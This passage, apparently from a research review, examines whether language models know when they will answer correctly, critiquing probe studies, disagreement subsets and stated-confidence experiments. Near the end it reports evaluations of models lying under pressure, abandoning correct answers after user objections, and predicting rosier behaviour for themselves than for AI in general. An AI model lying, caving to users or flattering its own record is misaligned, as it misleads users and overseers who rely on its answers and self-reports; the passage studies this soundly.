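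Besides removing difficulty, restricting the test to disagreements makes the peer's success predict the target's failure. In the example with 100 questions, a predictor that knows the peer's results has an AUROC of 0.76 on all the questions but 0 on the disagreements. A coin toss, which carries no information about the target, has an AUROC of 0.5 on both.

A lead over the outside probe on the disagreement subset therefore reflects self-knowledge only if the target's activations contain information about which questions it alone will get right. The lead could also arise because the outside probe relies on signs that its own model will succeed, which helped in training but cause errors on this subset.

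The absolute scores help to distinguish these explanations. The paper gives each lead both as a difference in AUROC and as a share of the distance from the best outside probe's score to a perfect score, which is enough to calculate both probes' scores to within about 0.02. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe's lead of 0.034 closes 6.8% of that distance, so the distance is 0.034 / 0.068 = 0.50. The best outside probe therefore scores about 0.50 and the self-probe about 0.53.

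Across the nine factual comparisons, the self-probes' layer averages range from 0.50 to 0.57. The self-probes for Llama on TriviaQA and Gemma on HotpotQA average about 0.50, so they barely predicted which model would be right. They beat the outside probes because those scored slightly below chance. The other seven self-probes averaged somewhat above 0.50, and all nine scored between about 0.53 and 0.59 at their best layers. Some of the advantage may therefore reflect real but limited information about the target.

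The activations may contain more information about correctness than these low scores show. The probes learned to predict correctness on all questions, so they gave most weight to features that separate easy questions from hard ones. On the subset, that part of a probe's output is mostly noise, which can hide a weaker signal specific to the target model.

Difficulty also doesn't always cancel as it does in the formula. Suppose a target of ability 0 and a peer of ability 2 answer four-option questions, with a 25% chance of guessing correctly. When they disagree about which questions they get right, the target is the correct one 14% of the time on questions of difficulty 0, but 46% of the time on questions of difficulty 5, where both are mostly guessing. The questions that only the target gets right therefore tend to be harder than those that only the peer gets right, so a probe that correctly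 gives easier questions higher scores will rank these two groups in the wrong order more often than not. Careless slips and mistakes in the answer key could have a similar effect in mathematics. This may be why Llama's self-probe had an implied AUROC of only about 0.38 on the MATH disagreements.

Ashuach and colleagues reply to a different objection, that questions that divide the models are often near the limit of their abilities, where activations might differ in a way that favours self-probes. They argue that greater difficulty should harm both kinds of probe equally, whereas the outside probes lost more. This answers the objection but doesn't rule out the handicap, because an outside probe that relies on its own model's success should lose more than a self-probe when the test contains only questions on which that success is misleading.

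The pattern across layers doesn't settle the question, because deeper layers of the target and the peer may each contain more about what that model has retrieved. The self-probe's information and the outside probe's disadvantage could therefore both grow with depth.

Chance adds further uncertainty. The factual subsets for the main pairs of models contain about 800 to 2,300 questions, so a single AUROC near 0.5 has a typical sampling error of 0.012 to 0.02, which is about the size of most of the layer-averaged leads. The error in the difference between the two probes may be smaller because both are tested on the same questions, and nine leads in the same direction are unlikely to be an accident. But the nine aren't independent, because they come from three models and three datasets. The significance tests also compare results across ten folds of the data whose training sets largely overlap,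 which tends to overstate the certainty of the results.

The GSM1K subsets are much smaller, at 142 to 216 questions, and the typical error is 0.04 to 0.05 even if right and wrong answers are evenly balanced. The best-layer figures are even less reliable. The self-probe score is the best of six or seven layers, while the outside score is the best across several models and all their layers, so chance has more opportunities to raise the outside score. The self-probe's large deficits on GSM1K are therefore poor evidence that other models' internal states reveal more about the target's correctness than its own do. MATH provides better evidence because its subsets have 2,500 to 3,000 questions. The MATH results make a self-probe lead as large as Gemma's 0.034 on TriviaQA unlikely, but a lead of 0.01 could easily have gone undetected.

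A fairer test would compare Llama's self-probe with a probe on Gemma's activations, using the questions on which Llama and Qwen disagree. Selecting these questions doesn't determine whether Gemma is right, so Gemma's correctness wouldn't always be the opposite of Llama's. The embedding model could serve the same purpose because it produces no answers. If the self-probe still outperformed both, the case for self-knowledge would be much stronger.

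Even a clear lead for predictors that use the target's activations would show only that those activations contain the information. Singh and colleagues argue that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection in the strong sense. Every computation in a language model uses its activations. Researchers can read the sentiment of a text from them, for example, but this doesn't show that the model is examining its own representation of sentiment. Similarly, a probe could find traces of a failed retrieval that the model never uses to judge whether it knows the answer.

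### Patterns in the questions

A probe that predicts correctness may be detecting something else that usually accompanies correctness. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tested how well a very weak external model could do. They built an assessor for Llama3-8B from the embeddings of a model with 22.7 million parameters, small enough to contain little factual knowledge. Its AUROCs on six datasets ranged from 0.667 to 0.826.

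Seo and colleagues identify several patterns that make this possible. Models do better in some subjects than others, and questions with two possible answers are easier to guess than open ones. Some answer keys are also incomplete. One lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, though he worked in several, so a model can give a true answer and be marked wrong. A probe can learn to predict failure on that type of question without learning anything about what the model knows.

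Results on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, show how much such patterns can matter. The small embedding model had an AUROC of 0.826, and a probe on Llama's own activations had 0.888. When Seo and colleagues put different subject areas in the training and test sets, these scores fell to 0.576 and 0.703, and the probe's lead grew from 0.06 to 0.13.

Seo and colleagues treat this lead as the contribution of self-awareness and suggest that probes use more information about the model when there are fewer shortcuts. The lead may have grown partly because improving on 0.826 is harder than improving on 0.576. It also includes anything about the question that Llama's activations reveal but a tiny embedding model can't capture, such as whether a person is well known. A larger external model can capture much of this. In Ashuach and colleagues' experiments, the 8-billion-parameter embedding model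 did only slightly worse than the self-probes on factual questions and matched them in mathematics.

Another result from Seo and colleagues is harder to explain by patterns in the questions. They told Llama to answer in one word and averaged the highest probabilities it gave for the first token of the answer. With separate subjects for training and testing, this average had an AUROC of 0.731 on ParaRel, higher than the probe's 0.703. A single number can encode little about a question's subject, so the result can't depend much on shortcuts of that kind. It may still reflect shared difficulty, because other models would probably also give lower top probabilities on many of the same questions.

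Ashuach and colleagues tested which parts of a question their probes used. They kept only each question's names and nouns and put them into a plain sentence saying that the text discusses them. On these sentences, self-probes kept 54% of their above-chance performance on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. They kept 76% on MATH, probably because a word like "eigenvalue" reveals the topic. On GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, they fell to about chance, since a mention of a savings account doesn't reveal how many steps a problem takes.

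Much of the factual signal therefore comes from which people and things the question mentions. That information could be public, as when a name is obscure to every model, or private, as when one model's training data included more about a person than another's. The experiment can't separate the two because the probes read the target's own response to the names.

### Recall without truth

If the private information concerns memory retrieval, it should fail to reveal an error when a model retrieves something false. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this by separating two kinds of factual error. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it has learned a strong association between Obama and Chicago, which they call an associated hallucination. For an obscure person, it may just produce a plausible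 city, which they call an unassociated hallucination.

To classify the errors, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. A large change means the answer depended on what the model had stored about the subject. They counted an error as associated if the change was greater than the average for correct answers. Of Llama3-8B's 12,293 answers, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors.

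They then measured how well several signals separated correct answers from each kind of error. The table shows AUROCs for Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B.

| Signal | Llama: associated errors | Llama: unassociated errors | Mistral: associated errors | Mistral: unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
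| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The probes were very good at detecting wrong answers that didn't depend on stored knowledge, but much worse at detecting false associations. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. They found the same contrast when they trained Llama to decline questions it would get wrong. It learned to decline 82% of new questions that led to errors that didn't depend on stored knowledge, but after separate training on false associations, it declined only 33% of new questions that led to that kind of error.

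Some of this contrast comes from how the errors were sorted. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the subject at least as strongly as an average correct answer does, so this group contains the errors most likely to resemble correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that their attention measurements partly follow from this definition. But they also found that altering the activations at the subject's name and at the last token affected correct answers and associated errors in similar ways, so the sorting doesn't fully explain the resemblance.

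Recall can still be a useful guide to correctness. About five in six of Llama's errors in this collection were unassociated, and a model that can detect failed recall will catch most of those. Recall is less useful for popular subjects. Among subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so nearly three in ten errors came from false associations.

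Information about recall isn't necessarily private either. For Llama, Wikipedia page views alone, which anyone can look up, had an AUROC of 0.87 on the unassociated errors, close to the last-token probe's 0.93. The remaining 0.06 might come from what Llama in particular has memorized, but another language model might also supply some of it, since it would contain more information about a subject than page views do.

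### Human difficulty

In mathematics, activations contain a good deal of information about what people find hard. Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, an American school competition, with difficulty estimates based on students' results. They trained probes to predict these estimates and, separately, each model's own success rate over repeated attempts. The rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the models' success rates.

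Human difficulty is fairly easy to recognise from the text. A predictor that used only the problem's words reached a correlation of 0.72 to 0.74 for human difficulty, compared with 0.25 to 0.47 for the models' success rates. The human estimates are probably also more precise, because they come from large numbers of students. For GPT-OSS-20B, Lugoloobi and colleagues had only five attempts per problem. If the model's true success rate on a problem is 60%, an estimate from five attempts has a typical error of 22 percentage points, which no probe can predict. But they made 50 attempts per problem with the smaller Qwen models, and the correlation was still only 0.64, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

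However, the probes trained on success captured more than human difficulty. At every level of reasoning effort, they predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human estimates did. The rank correlation between the probes' predictions and human difficulty also fell, from about 0.65 at low effort to 0.45 at high effort, as the model solved more of the problems that students find hard.

Lugoloobi and colleagues call this a model-specific notion of difficulty. It is specific to language models, or to this one, in that it differs from the human notion. A probe on another model's activations might still predict the same successes and failures, as such probes did on MATH.

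### The model's own verdict

Once a model has answered, its activations may reflect whether it will endorse the answer as well as whether the answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics problems and questions about actors in films, with eight attempts at each. For each question with both right and wrong attempts, Lu chose one of each and asked the model in a separate prompt whether it believed the answer was correct. The main analysis used only clear verdicts, where the probability of "yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3.

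Correctness and endorsement usually go together, so a probe trained on one will also learn the other. To tell which it follows, Lu looked at right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. One simple kind of probe takes the average activations for right answers, subtracts the average for wrong ones, and scores a new answer by how far its activations lie along the resulting direction. Rejected right answers should score higher than endorsed wrong ones if the direction represents correctness, and lower if it represents endorsement.

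Lu found the direction in one subject and tested it in the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, wrong answers that the model endorsed tended to score higher, with AUROCs for that ordering between 0.567 and 0.874. Lu derived the direction only from correctness labels, but when correctness and the model's opinion conflicted, the scores tended to follow the model's opinion.

Conflict cases have the same drawback as disagreement subsets. If a model's verdict is right for 80% of its answers, a predictor that copies the verdict is 80% accurate overall, but its AUROC for correctness on the conflicts is 0. The direction may therefore still be useful for ordinary answers despite the reversal, but we can't tell from good performance on those answers whether a probe has found correctness or belief.

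Lu also tried to isolate a direction for correctness by comparing right and wrong answers that were both endorsed or both rejected, and a direction for endorsement by comparing endorsed and rejected answers that were both right or both wrong. Lu then tested the directions from mathematics on film answers where endorsement and correctness conflicted. The endorsement direction scored above chance for every model, with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction always scored below chance, between 0.167 and 0.441. The signal that carried over was apparently closer to the model's belief in its answer than to whether the answer was right. Lu tested only simple linear directions, and only on questions the models sometimes got right and sometimes wrong.

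A model's verdict on its own answer can nevertheless contain information that the answer doesn't reveal. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma3-27B its own TriviaQA answers and asked whether each was correct. The model accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. A probe of its internal state at the line break just after the answer, before the request for a verdict, predicted that verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. A predictor that combined the answer's probability, the model's stated confidence and whether the answer was actually correct had an AUROC of 0.908.

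The same activations also gave some indication of whether the model could correct itself. Gemma answered each question again, and among the wrong answers that it changed, the probe predicted which new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, compared with 0.475 for the best combination of the model's outputs. When the researchers damaged the information about the answer elsewhere in the model, restoring the activations at the line break recovered the model's ability to detect errors, so it seems to use these activations to judge its answers.

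This partly answers Singh and colleagues' objection that a model may never use the information a probe can find. But these comparisons are between Gemma's activations and its own outputs, and don't include another model reading the same question and answer. A strong outside model could also check the answer, and might predict both Gemma's mistakes and how likely it is to correct them.

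## Does a model's stated confidence reflect its own ability or shared difficulty?

Most users can only ask a model whether it will get a question right, because they can't read its activations or fine-tune it on its answer history. Some systems use the reply to decide which questions to decline or send to another model. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) compared such replies from 20 models and found that they mostly combine an estimate of difficulty that the models share with each model's general tendency to answer yes or no.

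### Asking 20 models whether they can answer

The models ranged from Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Moran and Whiting used between 421 and 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks: SQuAD (general knowledge), MMLU-Pro, LegalBench (clauses in contracts), MATH, Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) and SciCode (scientific programming).

Before attempting a question, each model was asked whether it could answer correctly without some extra material. It wrote a brief explanation, then answered yes or no. The extra material was the Wikipedia passage containing the answer for SQuAD, the list of answer options for MMLU-Pro, and a worked solution for the mathematics problems. The models then attempted the questions without this material, so the researchers could compare each model's confidence with its result.

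The ability they were looking for, individuated metacognition, is close to self-knowledge but narrower. It means judging, without attempting a question, whether one particular model can answer it, using more than the signals that models share.

### One hidden scale, different thresholds

Two models can rank questions in the same order of difficulty and still give different answers, because one is more likely to answer yes.

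| | B answers yes | B answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A answers yes | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| A answers no | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Models A and B disagree on 40 questions, and the ordinary correlation between their answers is only 0.41. But whenever B answers yes, A does too. This would happen if both models ranked the questions identically and A had a lower threshold for answering yes.

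Tetrachoric correlation allows for such differences. It assumes that each model has a hidden continuous score for each question, that these scores follow a bell curve, and that the model answers yes when its score passes a threshold. Each model's share of yes answers determines its threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the correlation between the two models' hidden scores that would produce the observed number of questions on which both answer yes. With these thresholds, unrelated scores would produce 32 such questions and identical scores would produce 40. The table has 40, so the correlation is 1. If it had 36, the correlation would be about 0.4.

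Moran and Whiting calculated this correlation for every pair of models and used factor analysis to look for a small number of underlying scales, called factors, that could account for the correlations. If all 20 models had the same hidden scores, one factor would account for 100% of the variation. If the scores were unrelated, each of 20 factors would account for about 5%. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the largest factor would account for about 53%. The table shows the two largest factors in the models' confidence before they attempted the questions.

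| Benchmark | Largest factor | Second-largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 55% | 29% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 17% |
| SciCode | 37% | 18% |
| LegalBench | 36% | 31% |
| Omni-MATH | 36% | 21% |
| MATH | 25% | 12% |

The paper describes confidence on the factual benchmarks as approximately a single factor, which fits MMLU-Pro fairly well. On SQuAD, though, another factor accounts for 29% of the variation, and on LegalBench the two largest factors are nearly equal. Moran and Whiting attribute some of the extra structure to models that nearly always give the same answer. A model that answers yes to 98% of 1,000 questions answers no to only 20, so its correlations with other models are unreliable, and the noise can look like another factor. But on LegalBench both factors are larger than those the researchers got by shuffling each model's answers, so chance doesn't easily explain the second one.

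Removing material from the questions may also have strengthened the shared factor. Some SQuAD questions make little sense without their passage, and "Which of the following is true?" is unanswerable without the options. Every capable model should answer no to these, however well it performs on the subject. The largest factor accounts for the most variation on the two benchmarks where this problem is likely to be worst. The paper acknowledges that some of the removed material may have been necessary.

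On the three mathematics and programming benchmarks, the method fits poorly. Each correlation comes from a separate pair of models, so the correlations can contradict one another. If models A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. When the estimates violate such limits, some factors account for a negative share of the variation, which is impossible. This happened on SciCode and Omni-MATH. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* replaces such estimates with the nearest consistent set of correlations. Moran and Whiting instead treat their factor results for all three benchmarks as exploratory.

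Models appear to have habitual thresholds for answering yes. Those that answered yes often on one benchmark tended to do so on others, with a typical correlation of about 0.5, and the Gemini models were consistently the most overconfident. A model's share of yes answers also poorly predicted its accuracy, so the thresholds aren't evidence that models can estimate even their overall ability.

Newer models can show the same pattern. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study, six models judged which answer a 17-year-old had written. Their average stated confidence ranged from about 62 to 88 out of 100, and these differences between models were much larger than any difference in a model's confidence between right and wrong answers. Only Claude Fable 5 was significantly more confident when it was right, and the correlation was just 0.12. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok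 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong.

### Does shared confidence match actual difficulty?

A shared factor in confidence isn't necessarily a fault, because if models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions, their confidence should rise and fall together. One factor also dominated the models' results on the factual benchmarks, accounting for about 68% of the variation on SQuAD.

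Moran and Whiting therefore scored each question on both the main confidence factor and the main performance factor. The correlation between the two scores was 0.59 on SQuAD, 0.38 on MMLU-Pro and only 0.04 on LegalBench. They then removed the questions on which nearly all models agreed, keeping those where 10% to 90% of models were confident and 10% to 90% were right. The correlation fell to 0.23 on SQuAD, 0.19 on MMLU-Pro and −0.03 on LegalBench.

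Part of that drop comes from removing both ends of the scale, which lowers most correlations. By a standard formula, halving the spread of one of the two scores would be enough to lower a correlation from 0.59 to 0.34. Even so, the models' shared confidence seems best at identifying questions that almost every model gets right or almost every model gets wrong. It is much less informative about the questions in between, where a prediction would be most useful.

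### When one model is confident and the other isn't

Pairwise calibration tests self-knowledge more directly by checking whether model A does better than model B on questions where A is confident and B isn't. In this invented example, the two models have the same accuracy and answer yes equally often.

| Confidence | Only A right | Both right or both wrong | Only B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A confident | 6 | 12 | 2 |
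| Same answer from both | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Only B confident | 2 | 12 | 6 |

One model beats the other on eight of the questions where only A is confident and on eight where only B is confident. In each case, the confident model wins six of the eight. Moran and Whiting summarise such tables with Kendall's tau-b, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1 and adjusts for ties. Here it is 0.19. It would be zero if the more confident model won half of these questions.

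The actual averages were 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. In a table with the same proportions as the example, 0.037 would mean that the more confident model was correct on about 55% of the questions that only one of the two got right. The effect was statistically significant because there were many questions and model pairs.

Even this small effect may not be self-knowledge. Suppose a strong model can answer easy and medium questions, a weak model can answer only easy ones, and each correctly says which questions it can answer. On medium questions, the strong model is confident and right while the weak model is neither, so pairwise calibration is perfect. Yet both models may be using the same estimate of difficulty with different thresholds. Shared difficulty can't predict which of two equally strong models will do better on a particular question.

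Moran and Whiting therefore repeated the calculation with pairs of increasingly similar accuracy. As the gap in accuracy shrank, pairwise calibration fell to about zero on every benchmark except MATH. Fewer pairs have such similar accuracy, so these estimates are also less precise.

This comparison avoids the main weakness of the disagreement subsets used to test probes. On those subsets, a probe on another model's activations could lose because that model's success had become misleading. In this comparison, each model predicts only its own correctness, so a model that relies on shared difficulty should score zero on average instead of below chance.

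The test could in principle detect quite small amounts of self-knowledge. For two equally accurate models that answer yes to about as many questions as they get right, pairwise calibration is roughly

2 × self-advantage / √((1 − r) × (1 − s))

where the self-advantage is measured in AUROC, r is the correlation between the models' yes-or-no answers, and s is the correlation between their results. With both correlations at 0.5, a self-advantage of 0.01 gives a pairwise calibration of 0.04. The average of 0.037 on SQuAD is therefore about what one would expect from a self-advantage as small as those between fine-tuned models, and it disappeared once the models were matched for accuracy.

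To measure how much of the models' calibration is shared, the researchers also shuffled the questions separately for each model, keeping its confidence and result on each question together. Every model stayed as well calibrated as before, but two models no longer tended to find the same questions hard. Pairwise calibration rose far above its real value on every benchmark except MATH. So in the real data, one model's confidence must predict the other model's results almost as well as its own, which cancels out most of the difference between them.

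### The mathematics exception

On MATH, pairwise calibration stayed at about the same level even between equally accurate models, and for several pairs it exceeded 0.3. Moran and Whiting traced this to models trained to reason at length, which, when asked whether they could solve a problem, often solved it before answering yes or no.

To count such cases, the researchers wrote a simple detector with five signs of an attempted solution:

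- phrases such as "therefore" or "which gives"
- mathematical notation
- words for calculation, such as "substitute" or "simplify"
- numbered steps
- a length of more than 120 words

A response counted as an attempt if it had at least three of these signs. The researchers had no independent labels to test the detector against, but they read a sample of its decisions.

Moran and Whiting then divided the pairs by type of model. When one model was trained to reason and the other wasn't, the median pairwise calibration was 0.129. When both were reasoning models, or neither was, it wasn't statistically significant. They conclude that the reasoning models were computing their chances of success by trying the problem, and that this isn't the kind of self-knowledge they were looking for.

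The explanation is plausible but incomplete. A model that has just attempted a problem has information about its own attempt, so two reasoning models should also be able to predict their differences. Perhaps a model nearly always answers yes once it has reached any answer. Two such models would seldom differ in confidence, so the test would have little to measure.

Whether a model's attempt at a question counts as self-knowledge depends partly on why one wants to forecast its success. A user deciding whether to pay for a long answer gains little from a forecast that requires most of the same work. An outside model can also read and check the attempt once it is written out.

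### Predicting success from the explanation

Moran and Whiting also studied individual models, choosing a typical one for each benchmark and a second for SQuAD. They asked each model the same confidence question 20 times with random sampling and used the share of yes answers as its confidence estimate. They compared this estimate with the average of all the models' single answers and with simple logistic regressions trained on that model's graded results.

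One regression used 19 surface features of the question, such as its length and reading level. A second added 21 features of the model's written explanation, including its length and counts of hedges ("maybe") and self-corrections ("wait"). The table shows AUROCs.

| Benchmark and model | Model's own yes-rate | Average of all models | Question features | Question and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
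| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 | 0.662 | 0.788 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 | 0.634 | 0.703 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.635 | 0.706 |
| SciCode, Llama3.1-70B | 0.590 | 0.657 | 0.543 | 0.539 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.564 | 0.619 |
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 | 0.536 | 0.657 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 | 0.502 | 0.683 |

The average of all the models predicted success better than the model's own estimate in every row except MMLU-Pro, where the two were nearly equal. Asking one model 20 times averages out its random variation but not its consistent mistakes, while averaging over many models reduces both. The result therefore doesn't rule out some self-knowledge in the model's own answers.

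On LegalBench, MATH and MMLU-Pro, a regression on crude features of the question predicted correctness at least as well as the model's own judgement, and adding the explanation improved the prediction further. The regression had an advantage because, unlike the model, it was trained on the model's results on other questions. Still, the explanations contained information that the yes-or-no answers didn't.

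That information may again be about difficulty. The most influential feature in the researchers' fullest regression was the explanation's length, and longer explanations predicted failure. If all models write more about harder questions, GPT-4o's explanation might predict another model's failures just as well. Swapping explanations between models would test this. Regressions trained on one mathematics benchmark predicted failure on the other with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.68, but most other transfers were close to chance, so the wording that accompanies failure depends on the kind of task.

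### What stated confidence can miss

The main experiment used one yes-or-no answer from each model, sampled without randomness. This discards a lot of detail about how confident each model is. If model A has a 95% chance of success and model B has a 60% chance, both may answer yes, and pairwise calibration will count them as equally confident. Moran and Whiting chose this format because some companies don't reveal token probabilities and because models use percentage scales differently. Asking a model 20 times restores some of the missing detail, but they did that for only one or two models per benchmark and didn't use the results to compare pairs.

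A model's statements may also leave out information in its internal computations. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later commit to an answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. Token probabilities were more closely tied to correctness. A null result for stated confidence therefore doesn't imply one for activations, where probes found weak signs of self-knowledge on factual questions.

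A model's stated confidence can track its accuracy much less closely than an estimate trained on its results. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, asked ten open models to estimate their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before fine-tuning, the models' stated estimates had a correlation of only 0.04 with their actual accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its own results and read the estimate from a small added output instead of from its words. On topics left out of the training data, the correlation rose to 0.73. This gain doesn't show that the missing information is available only to the model itself, because an outside model trained on the same results might have done as well, as outside models nearly did in the comparisons between fine-tuned models.

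### Confidence signals as measures of difficulty

*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that a model can become more reliable without any self-knowledge by lowering its confidence on questions that seem difficult. Bao and colleagues measured how closely several signs of a model's confidence follow a problem's difficulty for other models. They used 500 competition mathematics problems from each of two datasets, E2H-AMC and HARP, and calculated difficulty from the seven other models' results.

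The main signal is inconsistency under rewording. A model answers seven versions of a problem, including a Chinese translation, that differ in wording or layout but have the same solution. Seven answers make 21 pairs, and inconsistency is the share of pairs that don't match. On one HARP problem, Qwen3-8B answered A three times and E twice, and gave no usable answer to the other two versions. The three As make 3 matching pairs and the two Es make 1, so the other 17 pairs don't match and inconsistency is 17/21 = 0.81. Qwen3-8B had answered the original version correctly, although 75% of the reference models got it wrong.

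Missing answers never count as a match, so trouble with unusual formats also raises the measured inconsistency. If the two missing answers had both been A, the inconsistency would have been only 0.48.

The table shows rank correlations with difficulty for other models. Bao and colleagues measured some signals on four or five models and others on all eight, so small differences between rows mean little.

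| Signal | E2H-AMC | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency under rewording | 0.557 | 0.532 |
| Variety of answers to the same wording | 0.508 | 0.509 |
| Length of the solution | 0.489 | 0.573 |
| Model's rating of the problem's difficulty | 0.390 | 0.466 |
| Stated uncertainty, as a number | 0.293 | 0.386 |
| Stated uncertainty, in words | 0.338 | 0.291 |
| Average uncertainty about the next token | 0.262 | 0.236 |

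A model's behavior predicted difficulty for other models better than its stated confidence did. The result also held outside mathematics. On MMLU, reading comprehension and logical deduction, inconsistency correlated with difficulty at 0.24 to 0.48 in all nine combinations of model and task.

A model's inconsistency on a problem contains information about how other models will do, even when the model itself answers correctly. Among problems the model had answered correctly, Bao and colleagues found that inconsistency correlated with difficulty at 0.550 on E2H-AMC and 0.423 on HARP, an average of 0.486. Inconsistency therefore doesn't predict difficulty only by identifying the model's own mistakes, which tend to fall on hard problems. Among problems the model got wrong, the correlation averaged only 0.179.

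The correlations in the table show that confidence and shared difficulty overlap, but not that confidence reflects only difficulty. Suppose a model's confidence is the sum of two unrelated parts with equal spread, one reflecting shared difficulty and the other reflecting private information that only that model has. Its correlation with difficulty would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is higher than any value in the table. A correlation of 0.557 is therefore compatible with confidence containing a lot of private information.

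The part of the signal that difficulty doesn't explain isn't necessarily private information. Seven answers give only a rough measure of inconsistency, and measured difficulty depends on the reference models. When Bao and colleagues split their eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated at 0.849 on E2H-AMC but only 0.519 on HARP. A better measure of difficulty would probably explain more of the signal.

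The result for correct answers is similarly ambiguous. Suppose a model would solve one problem in 95% of attempts and another in 55%, and gets both right. Its answers to rewordings of the second will probably vary more, and other models will probably find the second harder too. Looking only at correct answers holds the outcome constant but not the model's chance of success, so inconsistency could be measuring the model's own ability, which resembles that of other models. The reverse test would be more informative about self-knowledge. It would check whether inconsistency still predicts this model's success among problems that are equally hard for other models.

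Yax and colleagues found that on topics or datasets far from the training data, their fine-tuned models' estimates correlated more strongly with how consistently a model would choose the same option than with how often it would be right. For one model tested on medical questions, the correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The estimates were far too high when a model reliably picked the same wrong option, which is where consistency and accuracy differ most.

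### Do models describe themselves or AI in general?

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found the same pattern when models described their own behaviour. They used nine evaluations, covering behaviours such as bias, lying under pressure and giving in to users. In one, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer after a user objected, separately for each MMLU subject, and then had the model predict these rates. They tested nine models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning.

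When models predicted their own behaviour from a general description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of only 0.04 with what they did. Giving them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. When the researchers instead asked what capable AI agents in general would do on those questions, the answers predicted the model's behaviour about as well (0.28). Models' predictions about themselves also correlated nearly as well with other models' behaviour (0.25) as with their own (0.27).

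Asking models about "you" shifted their predictions without making them more specific to the model, much like the thresholds in yes-or-no confidence. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models that saw only the general description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Where a high rate is good, the self-predictions were higher.

One of the nine evaluations measures a model's accuracy in each MMLU subject. When models saw the exact questions, their predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.43 with their actual accuracy, compared with 0.40 for their predictions about AI agents in general and 0.83 for the average accuracy of other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy between subjects was specific to a particular model, so self-knowledge could explain little of it. This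 may not hold for individual questions, because two models with the same accuracy in a subject may know the answers to different questions.
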